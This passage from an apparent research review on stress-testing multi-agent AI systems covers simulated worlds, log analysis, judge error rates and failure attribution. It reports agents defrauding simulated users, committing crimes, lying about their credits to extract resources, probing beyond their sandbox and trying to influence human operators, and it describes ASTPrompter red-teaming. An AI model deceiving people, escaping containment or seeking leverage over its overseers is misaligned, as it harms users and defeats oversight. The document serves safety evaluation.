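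corrected risk = average of (predicted risk − β × simulated risk) + β × average simulated risk over further runs

Both averages cover scenarios similar to the new one. The factor β depends on how closely the simulated risks follow the predicted ones in those scenarios. If the two are unrelated, β is zero and the simulator has no influence. The method also addresses repetition by favouring scenarios unlike those it has already tested.

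With the same number of expensive tests, the method found up to twice as many failures as the other methods tried, and its failures were more varied. The tasks included driving, a robot arm and a four-legged robot. Two of the four target systems were simulations, so the results are only partial evidence of transfer to the real world. A twofold gain is tiny compared with the savings that importance sampling can achieve inside a simulator, but it reduces the most expensive part of testing.

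A search for the worst cases also cannot replace ordinary tests. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) examined eight autopilots and found that passing a critical test did not imply passing less critical ones. An autopilot might handle a car that pulls out right in front of it and still mishandle one that pulls out further ahead.

Some testers now use language models to invent driving scenarios, which could extend the search to variations the testers wouldn't think of. However, *A Survey on the Application of Large Language Models in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) reports that the models' errors include physically impossible movements and different results from identical prompts.

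### From vehicles to language-model agents

Researchers have already applied adaptive stress testing to language models. In *Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations*, Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues (2025) studied models that plan actions from unreliable sensor data. Their search rewords the prompt and alters the observations. *Map-Agnostic And Interactive Safety-Critical Scenario Generation via Multi-Objective Tree Search* (2026) describes this method as a tree search and reports its use on DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.2. These planners still work on physical tasks, where a tester can often say what went wrong.

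Failures are harder to search for in conversation. In *ASTPrompter*, Hardy, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained one language model to write fairly ordinary text that leads another to produce unsafe content. They replaced the crash with a safety classifier's score, and the disturbance's probability with the probability that the model under test would itself write the first model's text. The reward also covers exchanges in which each side's text seems harmless but the combination is unsafe, much like the messages in the refund log, which looked normal one at a time.

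The method elicited more unsafe content than earlier methods while using more probable text. But the same classifier guided the search and scored the results, so a search that exploited the classifier's mistakes would also have scored well. This problem is less likely with simulated car crashes, because the simulator only has to check whether two shapes overlap. Even for physical systems, though, *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) calls the lack of dependable pass-or-fail criteria the main obstacle.

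The probabilities are also weaker. A language model's probability for a message is not the frequency with which customers send it, and nothing like a roadside sensor can measure that frequency for a message nobody has sent before. Hardy and colleagues also divide the logarithm of the probability by the length of the text. This keeps long messages from looking improbable just because of their length, but the total no longer represents the probability of the whole conversation.

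Physics also limits the behaviour a search can try in simulated traffic, since a car can travel only a limited distance in half a second. A simulated customer can follow any message with any other, so a search over conversations may find failures that require behaviour no customer would show. A traffic search can also use distance to measure whether a crash is getting closer, but conversations have no general equivalent.

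In the refund shop, the method would work best on failures that the software records. A payment on a case still marked conditional is as clear a failure as a collision. The shop could also measure how often its order lookup times out, and the search could then look for the most likely combination of timeouts and delays that produces a wrong payment. Koren and Kochenderfer's version requires the tested system to respond the same way each time the same disturbances occur, so the tester would also have to control the randomness in the agents' answers, which may not be possible with a hosted model.

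Responsibility is even harder to carry over from traffic. A rule that counts only failures in which some agent behaved improperly would include the refund error, because Intake dropped a condition. But it could exclude price coordination among agents that each follow their own rules, even though customers pay more as a result.

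## Simulated worlds populated by language-model agents

In simulated traffic, formulas control the other road users, but researchers who study agents that talk to one another use language models for every role. They place the agents in a setting such as a social network, a town or a market. Nobody scripts the messages, so the agents can fail in ways that nobody planned. The logs can include dramatic events such as fraud, arson and extinction. How much researchers can learn about rare failures from these logs depends on how many independent runs they cover, whether the scenario encouraged the failure, and whether the harm required more than one agent.

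### How a world is built

*HAICOSYSTEM* (Zhou, Kim and colleagues, 2024) placed a single AI agent opposite a simulated user. *When AI Agents Collude Online* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) filled a social network with ordinary users and fraudsters. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), from the start-up Emergence AI, built towns of ten agents and ran them for up to 15 days.

| Part of the world | HAICOSYSTEM | Fraud benchmark | Emergence World |
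|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | One assistant and one simulated user | 100 ordinary users and 10 fraudsters | 10 townspeople, each with a profession |
| Goals | Set by the scenario and hidden from the other side | Fraudsters: earn as much as possible; users: follow their personality | Pursue the profession and stay alive |
| Tools | Imitated by a language model | Posts, likes, comments, private messages | More than 120, many tied to a place |
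| Contacts | The other party only | A random network and recommended posts | Anyone in the same place, or by message |
| Clock | Turns in a conversation | Steps in which every agent acts | New York time |

In Emergence World, the program starts an agent's turn by writing a prompt that contains the agent's role, the time and weather, the people nearby, the agent's relationships and memories, and the state of its needs. The model replies with one tool call, such as walking to the library or speaking to a neighbour. The program checks that the call is possible at the agent's location (agents can vote only at the town hall, for example), carries it out, updates the database and logs it. The agent can keep making calls until it ends its turn by naming its mood.

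Each agent has three kinds of memory: an automatic record of events, a diary it writes itself, and a label for its relationship with each neighbour. Memory is the main reason to run a world for a long time. Reid and colleagues point out that an agent's decisions depend on everything that has happened to it, so it may behave quite differently after several rounds than at the start.

In HAICOSYSTEM, GPT-4o plays the user, makes up the tools' replies and judges the result. Testers can therefore build a scenario around a system they could never experiment on, such as traffic control. Zhou and colleagues checked 100 conversations and found the simulated user believable in 92% of them and the tool replies free of critical errors in 94%. Believable users may still behave differently from real ones, which comparisons with human data could test.

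The contact network determines who can influence whom. Ren and colleagues linked each pair of agents with a probability of 0.1, which gives the average agent about 11 contacts. A recommendation program then chose which posts each agent saw, favouring posts that were recent, matched the agent's interests or came from authors with many followers.

Finally, the tester needs to be able to repeat a run. Saving the random seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices, lets the tester recreate the same personalities and contacts, but the models' answers may still vary. Ren and colleagues therefore switched off the randomness in the models' choice of words. This makes runs easier to repeat, but the experiment with 10,000 answers per query suggests that it also hides many rare harmful answers. Akkil and colleagues gave their agents live news and weather, which no seed can reproduce,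 though a tester can turn these feeds off.

### Adding faults and pressure

A simulated world that runs smoothly may never reach the conditions in which it fails. Reid and colleagues list disturbances that a tester can introduce, and the table gives examples for the refund shop.

| Disturbance | Example in the refund shop |
|---|---|
| Ambiguous instruction | A manager tells Intake to approve refunds "where reasonable" |
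| Conflicting goals | Payments must close cases quickly, while Policy must prevent losses |
| Withheld information | Only Policy can see the warehouse records |
| Faulty agent | Intake misreports every tenth case |
| Failing tool or channel | The order lookup times out at random |
| Deadline | All open cases must close by five o'clock |
| Sudden change | The refund policy changes while cases are open |

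They also suggest adding agents until the group's behaviour changes abruptly, and rewording prompts without changing their meaning. If such a rewording changes the outcome, the result is weak evidence about the system in general. The rules of conversation also matter, because the first agents to speak can steer the group and too many rounds of compromise can weaken a good proposal.

Each disturbance needs a comparison group of runs that start from the same point without it. If Payments sends a wrong refund after a timeout, the tester can't blame the timeout without knowing how often Payments makes the same mistake without one.

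### Failures that the scenario invites

HAICOSYSTEM has 132 scenarios in fields such as healthcare and finance. Zhou and colleagues ran each scenario with five different simulated users, which gave 660 conversations per model and 8,700 in all. The agents, which ran on models that are now old, behaved unsafely in 62% of cases.

The 62% is best read as the share of hard tests that the agents failed, not as a failure rate for ordinary use. Zhou and colleagues chose situations in which safety was at stake, and many of the simulated users were trying to cause harm. The researchers used GPT-4o to adapt 111 of the scenarios from existing datasets, most of them safety tests, and corrected the results. The judge was right about 90% of the time in a comparison with experts, which is accurate enough for a problem this common but not for a rare one.

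The fraud benchmark goes further by instructing its ten fraudsters, in the system prompt, to get money out of as many users as possible. Nearly all the models complied, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused only 0.3% of the time. This is a useful finding about refusals, but the failure was so common that finding it didn't require a simulation of 110 agents. The simulation was useful for measuring how well the fraud worked.

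Emergence World is harder to classify because its prompts forbid crime but also promote it. Every agent has an influence score that it must maintain. The prompt says that agents can raise their scores by writing good blog posts or getting proposals accepted, but also by punching and intimidating others. It then says that violence is criminal. The description of the arson tool reserves it for characters "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". One of the ten roles is to stir up conflict, through physical confrontation if necessary. Akkil and colleagues say they included the criminal tools to create moral dilemmas.

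Given this invitation, some agents predictably committed crimes, but the models differed surprisingly in how they responded. The crime totals below come from a company post, Emergence AI's *Emergence World*, and the other columns come mostly from the paper. An agent "dies" when its energy runs out or the others vote to remove it.

| Model in the town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Lies confirmed from records |
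|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 5 |
| Mixture of all four | 3 | 352 | 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, after about 4 days | 183 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0, within 7 days | 2 | 0 |

GPT-5-mini's agents committed two crimes, but they did too little of anything to stay alive, so the low count is not a sign of safety. Fortune (2026) described the Claude town as largely stable and democratic, with no crime. That town also had the most confirmed lies. In a typical lie, an agent told its neighbours that it had no credits left and would shut down unless they sent some, when the ledger showed that it still had credits. The count excludes 11 other falsehoods that the agents had declared to be experiments.

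For the study of unexpected failures, I would put more weight on the lies than on the fires.

Akkil and colleagues had built a tool for arson but none for lying, so they could confirm the lies only by comparing messages with the ledger. Similarly, a reader could see the fault in the refund log only by comparing separate entries.

### Whether the harm needs several agents

HAICOSYSTEM tests one AI agent at a time, so the failures it finds involve interaction with a user and tools but not with other agents. Zhou and colleagues still found up to three times as many risks in its conversations as in single-message tests. Well-meaning users sometimes prevented harm by volunteering information the agent needed.

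Ren and colleagues tested the effect of coordination by running the same fraud with and without a private channel in which the fraudsters could share information and plan. When DeepSeek-R1 played the fraudsters, 41% of the ordinary users lost money with the channel and 17% without it. The share of private conversations that ended in a payment also fell without the channel, from 60% to 35%. The fraudsters had the same instructions in both cases, so the difference is evidence that coordination increased the harm.

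Judging from the logs, coordination seems to have helped the fraudsters target the same users and keep their posts in circulation. With DeepSeek-R1, two or more fraudsters privately contacted 41% of ordinary users, compared with 6% for DeepSeek-V3, a less successful model. DeepSeek-R1 also wrote 396 posts and 1,548 comments, while GPT-4o wrote 204 posts and 193 comments. The recommendation program favoured fresh activity, so DeepSeek-R1's scams kept reappearing. Activity alone was not enough, however, since Qwen-2.5-72B wrote more posts than DeepSeek-R1 (534) but defrauded only 2% of users.

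The length of a conversation mattered as well. The table gives the share of private conversations that ended in a payment.

| Rounds of conversation | Fraudsters played by DeepSeek-R1 | Fraudsters played by Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10.8% | 10.2% |
| 10 | 26.5% | 25.5% |
| 20 | 37.3% | 45.9% |
| 30 | 43.3% | 45.9% |
| 40 | 60.2% | 76.5% |

DeepSeek-R1 defrauded 41% of all users and Claude Sonnet 4 defrauded 17%, because DeepSeek-R1 was better at reaching people. A test that stopped after five rounds would have shown two similar models with moderate success rates. A test of single conversations lasting 20 rounds or more would have shown Claude Sonnet 4 to be the more dangerous model.

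The evidence from the mixed town is weaker. Two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 crimes the paper reports there. Gemini agents were about as violent in a town of their own, where 5.3% of their actions were violations, compared with 4.2% in the mixed town. Most of the harm therefore did not depend on mixing models.

Akkil and colleagues nevertheless argue that agents pick up the norms of those around them, which they call normative drift. Their best example is Kade, an agent running on Claude. In the Claude town, Kade took 1,826 actions without a violation. In the mixed town, Flora burned down Kade's home twice, and Kade then threatened Flora once and stole from it twice, its only violations in 4,122 actions. At that rate, an agent would still have about a 26% chance of committing no violations in 1,826 actions, so the difference between Kade's two totals is weak evidence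 of drift. Kade's logged threat is better evidence because it mentions the fires, but it points to retaliation against one agent rather than the adoption of a new norm.

Grok's violation rate fell from 4.6% in its own town to 0.4% in the mixed one. Akkil and colleagues suggest that calmer neighbours restrained it. However, Grok filled only three of the ten roles in the mixed town, and Gemini had the role of stirring up conflict. Rotating the models through the roles would help separate the effect of the neighbours from the effect of the roles.

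### Hundreds of offences in a single run

The 683 crimes in the Gemini town all come from one run. Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and report the same broad outcome each time, but they published detailed figures for only one run per town.

Crimes within a run are not independent. In the Grok town, one agent punched another, the victim hit back within a minute, and five agents had committed violations by the end of the first day. In the Claude town, the 29 statements that a judge model flagged as deceptive came from about six episodes, because telling the same lie to five neighbours counted as five lies. Hundreds of crimes in a town may therefore have only a few separate causes.

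The published sample contains only one Grok town, which died out. At 95% confidence, that result is compatible with a true extinction probability anywhere from 2.5% to 100%. If five runs had all ended in extinction, the lower limit would still be 48%. To show that extinction happens in fewer than 1% of runs, a tester would need 299 runs with no extinctions. Because the towns' clocks follow real New York time, the tester would have to run them one after another for about 12 years or run 299 towns at once.

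Even the totals are uncertain. The company post gives 352 crimes for the mixed town, and the paper gives 237. The paper also gives the number of fires Flora set as 28 in one passage and 56 in another. It suggests that crime in the mixed town may have levelled off because the agents were developing restraint. Emergence AI mentions a simpler possible reason, that seven of the ten agents had died. Crimes per action would be a better measure than crimes per town, but the result would still come from a single run.

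The fraud results have a similar weakness. Ren and colleagues give one figure per setting, with no range across repeated runs. For what appears to be the same set-up, with DeepSeek-V3 defrauding users played by Qwen-2.5-32B, they report 11%, 12% and 15% in different tables. The 100 users also read the same posts and can warn one another, so their outcomes aren't independent. Small differences therefore mean little. With warning labels, the share of users defrauded by Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 10% to 8%, which could easily be chance. The drop in DeepSeek-V3's share from 15% to 3% when a monitor banned suspicious accounts is more convincing.

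### A small market and unfamiliar attacks

A much simpler world allows many more runs. *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, by Huang, Payne and colleagues at Microsoft, describes a simulated market with one buyer and one seller, who negotiate for up to five turns. The seller has ten coffee beans and values each at $4. The buyer has $30 and values each bean at $8. Any price between $4 and $8 per bean benefits both. A seller who accepts less than $4 has made a clear mistake, which can be detected without a judge model.

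When GPT-5 played both sides without special instructions, all 1,000 negotiations ended within the range that benefits both. By the rule of three, the rate of bad deals under those conditions is probably below 0.3%. The researchers then looked for tactics that would make the seller fail.

Huang and colleagues first asked a language model for manipulative tactics. It produced standard ones, such as an extreme opening offer, planned concessions and appeals to authority, and the sellers handled these well. The researchers think the attacks and the defences have a common origin. Models learn about manipulation from human writing, and testers try the tricks they can imagine, so a model asked for an attack tends to suggest one that other models have already learned to resist.

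To get less familiar tactics, they gave the model one Wikipedia article at a time and asked it to build a tactic from the content, even if the subject had nothing to do with trade. About 2,500 articles yielded roughly 30,000 tactics, many of them absurd. With these tactics, sellers running on GPT-5 took a loss in 0.5% of negotiations, compared with 0.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 17.1% for the small model Qwen3-4B.

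This is closer to the study of rare failures than the towns are, because there were thousands of separate runs and the failure was uncommon in the stronger models. But every buyer was told to manipulate the seller. The 0.5% applies to a set of generated tactics, and nobody knows how often real buyers would use anything similar. Huang and colleagues also give no loss rate for the standard tactics, so their figures don't show how much the strange ones added.

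The same problem probably affects synthetic data more widely. Ren and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 write their scam posts from an existing classification of frauds. This covers known scams well but is unlikely to produce a new one. A tester who asks a model for 10,000 customer complaints may likewise get many versions of the typical complaint. Outside material, such as encyclopaedia articles or real complaints, can add variety that a longer prompt might not.

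A market with two agents can't show how problems spread. In earlier work with a larger simulated market, Microsoft's researchers found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune to malicious instructions hidden in messages. But when they built networks of agents, a single malicious message passed through more than 100 agents, even with a model as strong as GPT-5.

### Scale, fidelity and the funders' criteria

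The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Sandboxes and Testbeds*, a call for research proposals, asks for simulated worlds that are scalable, faithful to the behaviour of frontier agents, externally valid, secure and reproducible. Scalability and faithfulness conflict because frontier models cost more per turn and large worlds need many turns.

A small simulated world is sometimes enough. Ren and colleagues enlarged their network from 110 agents to 1,100 while keeping the proportion of fraudsters the same. After 50 steps, the fraudsters had deceived 7.4% of users in the large network and 13% in the small one. After 100 steps, the figures were 16.5% and 18%. In this comparison, network size affected how fast the fraud spread more than the share of users it eventually deceived.

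The choice of model made a much bigger difference. DeepSeek-V3 defrauded 11% of the ordinary users when Qwen-2.5-32B played them, but 1% when DeepSeek-V3 played them as well. The result depends so heavily on which model plays the victims that it can't predict how often humans would be defrauded. Akkil and colleagues used cheaper versions of each company's models to save money, and they warn that the flagship versions might behave differently.

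Like Hammond and colleagues, the Cooperative AI Foundation suggests using distilled models, which are small models trained to imitate a large one. A tester can check whether a distilled model copies the large model's common behaviour by running both in the same small world, but rare failures are harder to copy. Suppose a frontier agent drops a condition once in a million messages. A training set of 100,000 messages would probably contain no example of this failure for the small model to learn from. The small model might also add mistakes of its own. In the coffee market, Qwen3-4B's loss rate was 34 times GPT-5's. Qwen3-4B is not distilled from GPT-5, but the difference gives an idea of how misleading a weak substitute can be.

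Small models could still help with the search. A tester could use them to find dangerous situations with little compute, then rerun the most promising ones with the models that will be deployed, much as researchers have combined quick simulations of robots with a few resource-intensive trials. This would find failures that both models share but miss those that occur only in the larger one.

More detail doesn't guarantee external validity. Reid and colleagues warn that a more complex simulation may look more realistic in general but be harder to fit to any particular system. Emergence World has weather, newspapers and a constitution, but its agents must win votes to avoid running out of energy, a condition no company plans to impose on deployed agents. The agents' prompts also describe the world as artificial, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently. The foundation invites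 proposals for using records from real deployments to design such worlds and check their validity.

Simulated worlds become harder to secure as the agents' tools become more realistic. The agents in Emergence World had limited internet access. According to Emergence AI, some of them recognised that other "worlds" existed and tried to interact with those worlds in ways the company had not anticipated, and one tested whether its public posts could influence the human operators. After agents in a supposedly isolated test attacked Hugging Face, testers have good reason to treat such behaviour as a practical risk.

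It may become impossible to reproduce a run exactly once a company withdraws the model it used. Akkil and colleagues have released their prompts, settings and logs, so other researchers can at least count the crimes again and look for failures the first analysis missed. The logs from the five towns contain 70,489 actions, which would take one person almost 200 hours to read once at ten seconds per action.

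## Finding failures in interaction logs

One person could read the logs of five simulated towns in a few weeks, but capturing a rare failure may take a million logs, which is too many to read. Researchers therefore narrow the logs down in stages, though each stage can discard the failure they are looking for. Programs first restructure the logs, apply rules, score how unusual each run is and group similar runs. A judge model then labels what remains, people check the labels, and researchers rerun the simulation to test what caused the harm.

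### Sequences, graphs and state machines

The simplest structure for a log is a sequence of events, each with a type and some details. For example, looking up the order for case 771 and looking up the order for case 772 are the same type of event with different details. A sequence shows when events happened relative to each other, but not which events depended on earlier ones.

*Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu et al., 2026) also turns each run into a graph. Each model answer and tool result is a node, with arrows to the later events that depended on it. In the refund log, arrows would lead from Policy's answer to Intake's message and from there to the payment. A program could follow the arrows back from the payment and check whether the condition was still present at each step.

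A state machine summarises many runs as a list of the situations a case can be in and the permitted moves between them. A refund might go from "opened" to "conditional" to "returned" to "paid", so a jump from "conditional" to "paid" would stand out. A program can infer a state machine from logs, but if those logs already contain that jump, the program may learn it as a permitted move.

### Rules for known failures

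Simple rules can be effective when a failure has a precise definition. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) tested a rule that recalculates an agent's stated total from the tool results the agent received. The rule caught 60% of failures, or 96% when combined with a check that the agent had made every required tool call. It raised no false alarms in 63 healthy runs. On the same runs, a statistical monitor caught 54% of failures and wrongly flagged 17% of healthy runs.

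By the rule of three, 63 runs without a false alarm show only that the false-alarm rate is probably below about 5%. Another of Dubey's rules, which checks whether tool results have the expected format, raised no false alarms in 1,825 healthy runs, so its rate is probably below 0.16%. Even a rate of 0.16% could mean 1,600 false alarms in a million runs. But a tester can usually find out why a rule raised a false alarm and correct the rule, which is much harder with a language model.

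### Scoring unusual runs

Anomaly scoring doesn't require a list of failures. A program learns from healthy runs what usually happens next, then measures how much each new step differs from its prediction. Dubey's main monitor uses the text of each step, the tool calls and, where available, the token probabilities. An agent may go wrong gradually, with each step only slightly odd, so the monitor keeps a running total:

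new total = max(0, old total + surprise at this step − allowance)

Suppose the allowance is 0.5 and the monitor raises an alarm when the total reaches 4. In a healthy run, the surprise averages about zero, so the total keeps returning to zero. If an agent's surprise is 1 at every step, the total grows by 0.5 per step and triggers the alarm at the eighth, even though no single step was remarkable. In practice, the tester sets the alarm level using healthy runs, for example at a total that only 5% of them reach.

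Dubey's monitor works better when a run continues for longer after the failure begins. It detected 40 percentage points more failures than a method that scored each step separately when the run continued for at least nine steps, but only 9 points more when it continued for three or fewer. In a collection of 771 failed runs assembled by other researchers, 61% ended within three steps of the start of the failure. The monitor caught only 4.8% of these failures at an alarm level intended to flag 5% of healthy runs, so it did about as well as flagging runs at random.

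The monitor also has to be trained separately for each system. After training on runs from agents that used one model, it could not distinguish failed from healthy runs on another model, even with the same tasks and tools, and it raised false alarms on 75% of the healthy runs. After training on the second model's healthy runs, it ranked a failed run above a healthy one 88.5% of the time.

Dubey injected most of the failures in these tests. On a small set of failures that arose naturally, the monitor more often ranked the failed run below the healthy one. Good results on injected failures may therefore be weak evidence of how well the monitor detects natural ones.

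### Unusual runs and harmful runs

An anomaly score measures how much a run differs from earlier runs. Whether the run is harmful depends on what it does to people, money or property. A run in the refund shop could be anomalous, harmful, both or neither.

| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Common | Payments refunds a customer after the kettle comes back | Policy quotes an out-of-date refund limit in every case |
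| Unusual | A customer complains in verse | Intake drops a condition from an approval |

A good anomaly score might flag the dropped condition, but it would also flag the verse. It would miss the out-of-date limit because the healthy runs it was trained on would contain the same mistake.

In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found examples of both problems when they deliberately damaged messages between agents. Their experiments covered more than 29,000 runs. Among 8,335 failures with complete detection records, 20.7% gave no immediate signal that anything was wrong. The share was 76.2% when a message arrived with part of its content missing, like Intake's message to Payments. The damage also affected the system's later behaviour in 1,457 runs that still succeeded.

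Successful runs also contain many ordinary mistakes. Pitre and colleagues had a language model list the errors in 500 successful debates without telling it the outcomes. It found at least one error in 91.2% of them. Reasoning errors appeared in 35% of both successful and failed debates, but agents persisted with a wrong interpretation after a correction in 60% of failed debates and only 8% of successful ones.

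*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) reports a similar contrast for agents running on Gemini 3 Flash. The agents repeated steps in 71% of failed runs and 59% of successful ones, so repetition is a poor warning sign. Incorrect verification was a much better one, occurring in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. A tester who reads only failed runs could mistake a common behavior for a cause of failure.

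### Clusters and lists of failure types

Clustering groups similar runs so that a person can read a few examples instead of hundreds. Pitre and colleagues used it to classify their 3,211 failed trajectories. A language model summarised each run and gave it three to eight short tags, such as "ignored a correction", with supporting evidence. The researchers sorted the tags into six broad categories. They converted the tags that fitted none of these into lists of numbers, with similar phrases getting similar numbers, and a program merged the closest ones into clusters. A second model reviewed the clusters and suggested new labels where necessary, and the final list has 26 fine-grained labels.

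An earlier list, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), was published in 2025. Experts read records of agents at work and identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups: faults in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and weak verification. According to Dubey, the accompanying collection contains more than 1,600 annotated runs. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) notes that a language-model judge made annotation on this scale possible.

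Any such list depends on which systems were studied. The agents in the MAST collection shared a workspace and a central coordinator. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studied agents that each keep private information and found failures with no MAST equivalent, including "undiscovered capability". Some MAST failures, such as losing a shared conversation history, don't occur among these agents.

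Pitre and colleagues also measured how many of the 26 labels appear in random samples of their runs. On average, a sample of 50 runs contains 80.8% of the labels, 200 runs contain 91.9%, 500 contain 95.4% and 2,000 contain 99.2%. Small samples tend to miss the rare labels. For example, only 14 of the 3,211 runs have the label for misreading a tool's output, so a random sample of 50 has about a 20% chance of including at least one of them.

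The curve has to reach 100% at 3,211 runs, because those runs define the labels. It therefore can't show whether 2,000 runs are enough to find nearly every kind of failure, or how many new kinds another 3,000 would add. If a kind of failure accounts for one failure in 10,000, there is a 73% chance that it doesn't appear in the collection. The collection also came from only 7,300 tasks, so it is very unlikely to include a failure that occurs once in a million tasks.

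Clustering can make rare failures harder to find, because a single example doesn't form a cluster. One of the quality measures that Pitre and colleagues use also gives higher scores to labels that cover at least 5% of the runs. This makes sense for a general list but not for a search for rare failures. In that search, a tester should keep the tags that fit no cluster and read them individually. Some will be noise, but one could be the only example of a new failure. The Good–Turing estimate of what remains undiscovered also depends on counting these one-off cases.

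### Judges and the base rate

How well a judge works depends heavily on how the tester uses it. Pitre and colleagues produced labels in several steps, and these agreed well with human labels (F1 of 0.84 for fine-grained labels and 0.91 for broad ones). Language models did much worse when labeling a whole debate in one step, especially with fine-grained labels.

Dubey found that a judge running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, now an old model, caught 54.8% of failures and wrongly flagged 5.2% of healthy runs. Earlier in the analysis, Dubey had assumed rates of 90% and 2%. The judge caught every agent that drifted from its goal but only 18% of the cases with corrupted content. Judges can also disagree. In *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, several models received the same final responses and correct answers but disagreed about why runs had failed.

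Even a much better judge performs poorly when failures are rare. Suppose a tester has a million logs, of which 100 contain a failure. The judge has a sensitivity of 95%, meaning that it flags 95% of the logs that contain a failure, and a specificity of 99%, meaning that it passes 99% of the logs that don't.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful logs | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless logs | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
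| All logs | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

The judge labels about 99% of all logs correctly, but only 95 of its 10,094 alarms are correct, a precision of 0.94%. With the error rates that Dubey measured, it would find about 55 failures and raise about 52,000 false alarms.

Even if the judge caught every failure, its precision would hardly change, reaching only 0.99% at the same specificity. For half its alarms to be correct, the judge could wrongly flag only about one in 10,500 harmless logs. To show with 95% confidence that its false alarm rate was this low, the tester would need to run it on more than 31,000 harmless logs without a single false alarm.

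A second judge with the same error rates would raise the precision to 47% if its mistakes were independent of the first judge's, because it would confirm about 90 of the 95 real failures and only 100 of the 9,999 false alarms. But two judges built on similar models may misread the same logs, and then the second would confirm many of the first one's mistakes.

### Correcting a failure rate for the judge's errors

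If a tester needs only the number of failures, it might seem possible to subtract the expected false alarms. Let p be the true share of harmful logs, s the sensitivity and c the specificity. The judge flags a share q of all logs:

q = p × s + (1 − p) × (1 − c)

The first term is the harmful logs it catches, and the second is the harmless logs it flags by mistake. Solving for p gives

p = (q + c − 1) / (s + c − 1).

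In the example, q is 0.010094, so

p = (0.010094 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.000094 / 0.94 = 0.0001,

which is the correct answer of 100 failures in a million logs. But the tester has to know the judge's specificity very precisely. The true value in the table is 99%.

| Specificity the tester assumes | Estimated failures in a million logs |
|---|---|
| 98.9% | −965 |
| 98.99% | −6 |
| 99% | 100 |
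| 99.01% | 206 |
| 99.1% | 1,163 |

An error of 0.01 percentage points in the specificity doubles the estimate or makes it negative. To get the standard error that low, people would have to label about 990,000 harmless logs, nearly as many as the tester hoped to avoid reading. Even if the tester knew the specificity exactly, the number of false alarms would typically vary by about 100 by chance, as much as the number of real failures.

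Sensitivity matters far less. If the tester assumes 85% instead of 95%, the estimate is 112. The correction also works well for common failures. If 20% of logs were harmful, assuming a specificity of 98.9% instead of 99% would lower the estimate only from 20% to 19.9%.

When failures are rare, it is better to have people read the logs the judge flagged. If the readers made no mistakes, reading all 10,094 would confirm 95 failures. They could then read 10,000 random logs from those the judge passed. They would probably find no failures, which would put an upper bound of about 300 on the number the judge missed. The tester could then report a total of between 95 and about 390 failures. This range is wide, but the formula could match it only with a nearly perfect measurement of specificity.

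### Review by people

Human reviewers make mistakes too, and the SymFail dataset provides some evidence of how often they disagree. Luan and colleagues built it by running 200 web tasks on each of three multi-agent systems and keeping 536 failures from the 600 runs. Three people independently classified each failure and picked the earliest point in the log where someone could have intervened. A fourth person then reviewed each case and made the final decision.

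All three reviewers picked the same point in 74% of cases, and at least two did in 96%. Their agreement on the main type of failure was lower, at 0.62 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In 21% of cases, the fourth reviewer's list of failure types differed from the combined list of the other three. The benchmarks' own checks had already confirmed these failures. Without such checks, reviewers would also have to decide whether anything had gone wrong.

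A list of failure types can influence what reviewers notice, so Pitre and colleagues asked people to describe the errors in 200 failed debates before showing them the list. Of the errors people described, 93.4% matched one of the list's fine-grained labels. The remaining 6.6% would be a good place to look for unfamiliar failures.

### Finding the responsible agent and step

After confirming a failure, the tester needs to know which agent caused it and at which step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the "mistake step" as the earliest step whose error ultimately makes the system fail. In the refund log, this is Intake's message at 10:02:23. A program that selected Intake's earlier message at 10:02:14 would identify the right agent but the wrong step.

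Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested automated methods for identifying the agent and the step responsible for a failure. Their dataset, Who&When, has only 184 annotated runs, taken from 127 multi-agent systems. The best accuracy was 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step, and some methods did worse than random guessing.

Newer models have improved the results only modestly. *ReCast* (2026) tested three current models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, on Who&When and another dataset. When the models examined a log step by step, their first guess at which step contained the mistake was correct 11% to 32% of the time, depending on the model and the set of logs.

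Some of these errors are less serious than the scores suggest. *DeFA* (2026) notes that some failures in a later dataset have several acceptable answers, and reports how often a program picks a step within one or three steps of the annotated step. An investigator who starts three steps away will probably still find the mistake.

Other features of these tests can make attribution look easier than it is. Who&When supplies the correct answer to each task, but *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that investigators of real failures often don't have it. Logs with planted errors can also contain clues to the errors' locations. *BLADE* (2026), which presents another attribution method, removed these clues and withheld the correct answers.

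Assigning each failure to a single step is also a problem when more than one step could have prevented it. In the refund shop, the money would not have been paid out if Intake had passed on the condition, or if Payments had checked the case status first. The definition assigns the failure to Intake because its mistake came first, but the shop might find it easier to fix Payments.

### Rerunning from an earlier point

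A rerun can test whether a suspected message caused the harm. The tester restores the run to the moment before the message, changes only that message, and lets the agents continue. For the refund failure, the tester would add the missing condition to Intake's message and see whether Payments still issued the refund.

The tester needs many reruns with the corrected message and, for comparison, many with the original:

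effect of the message = share of reruns that fail with the original − share that fail with the correction

If 90 of 100 reruns fail with the original message and 5 of 100 fail with the corrected one, the original message raises the chance of failure by 85 percentage points. If 40 fail in both groups, the message probably makes little difference.

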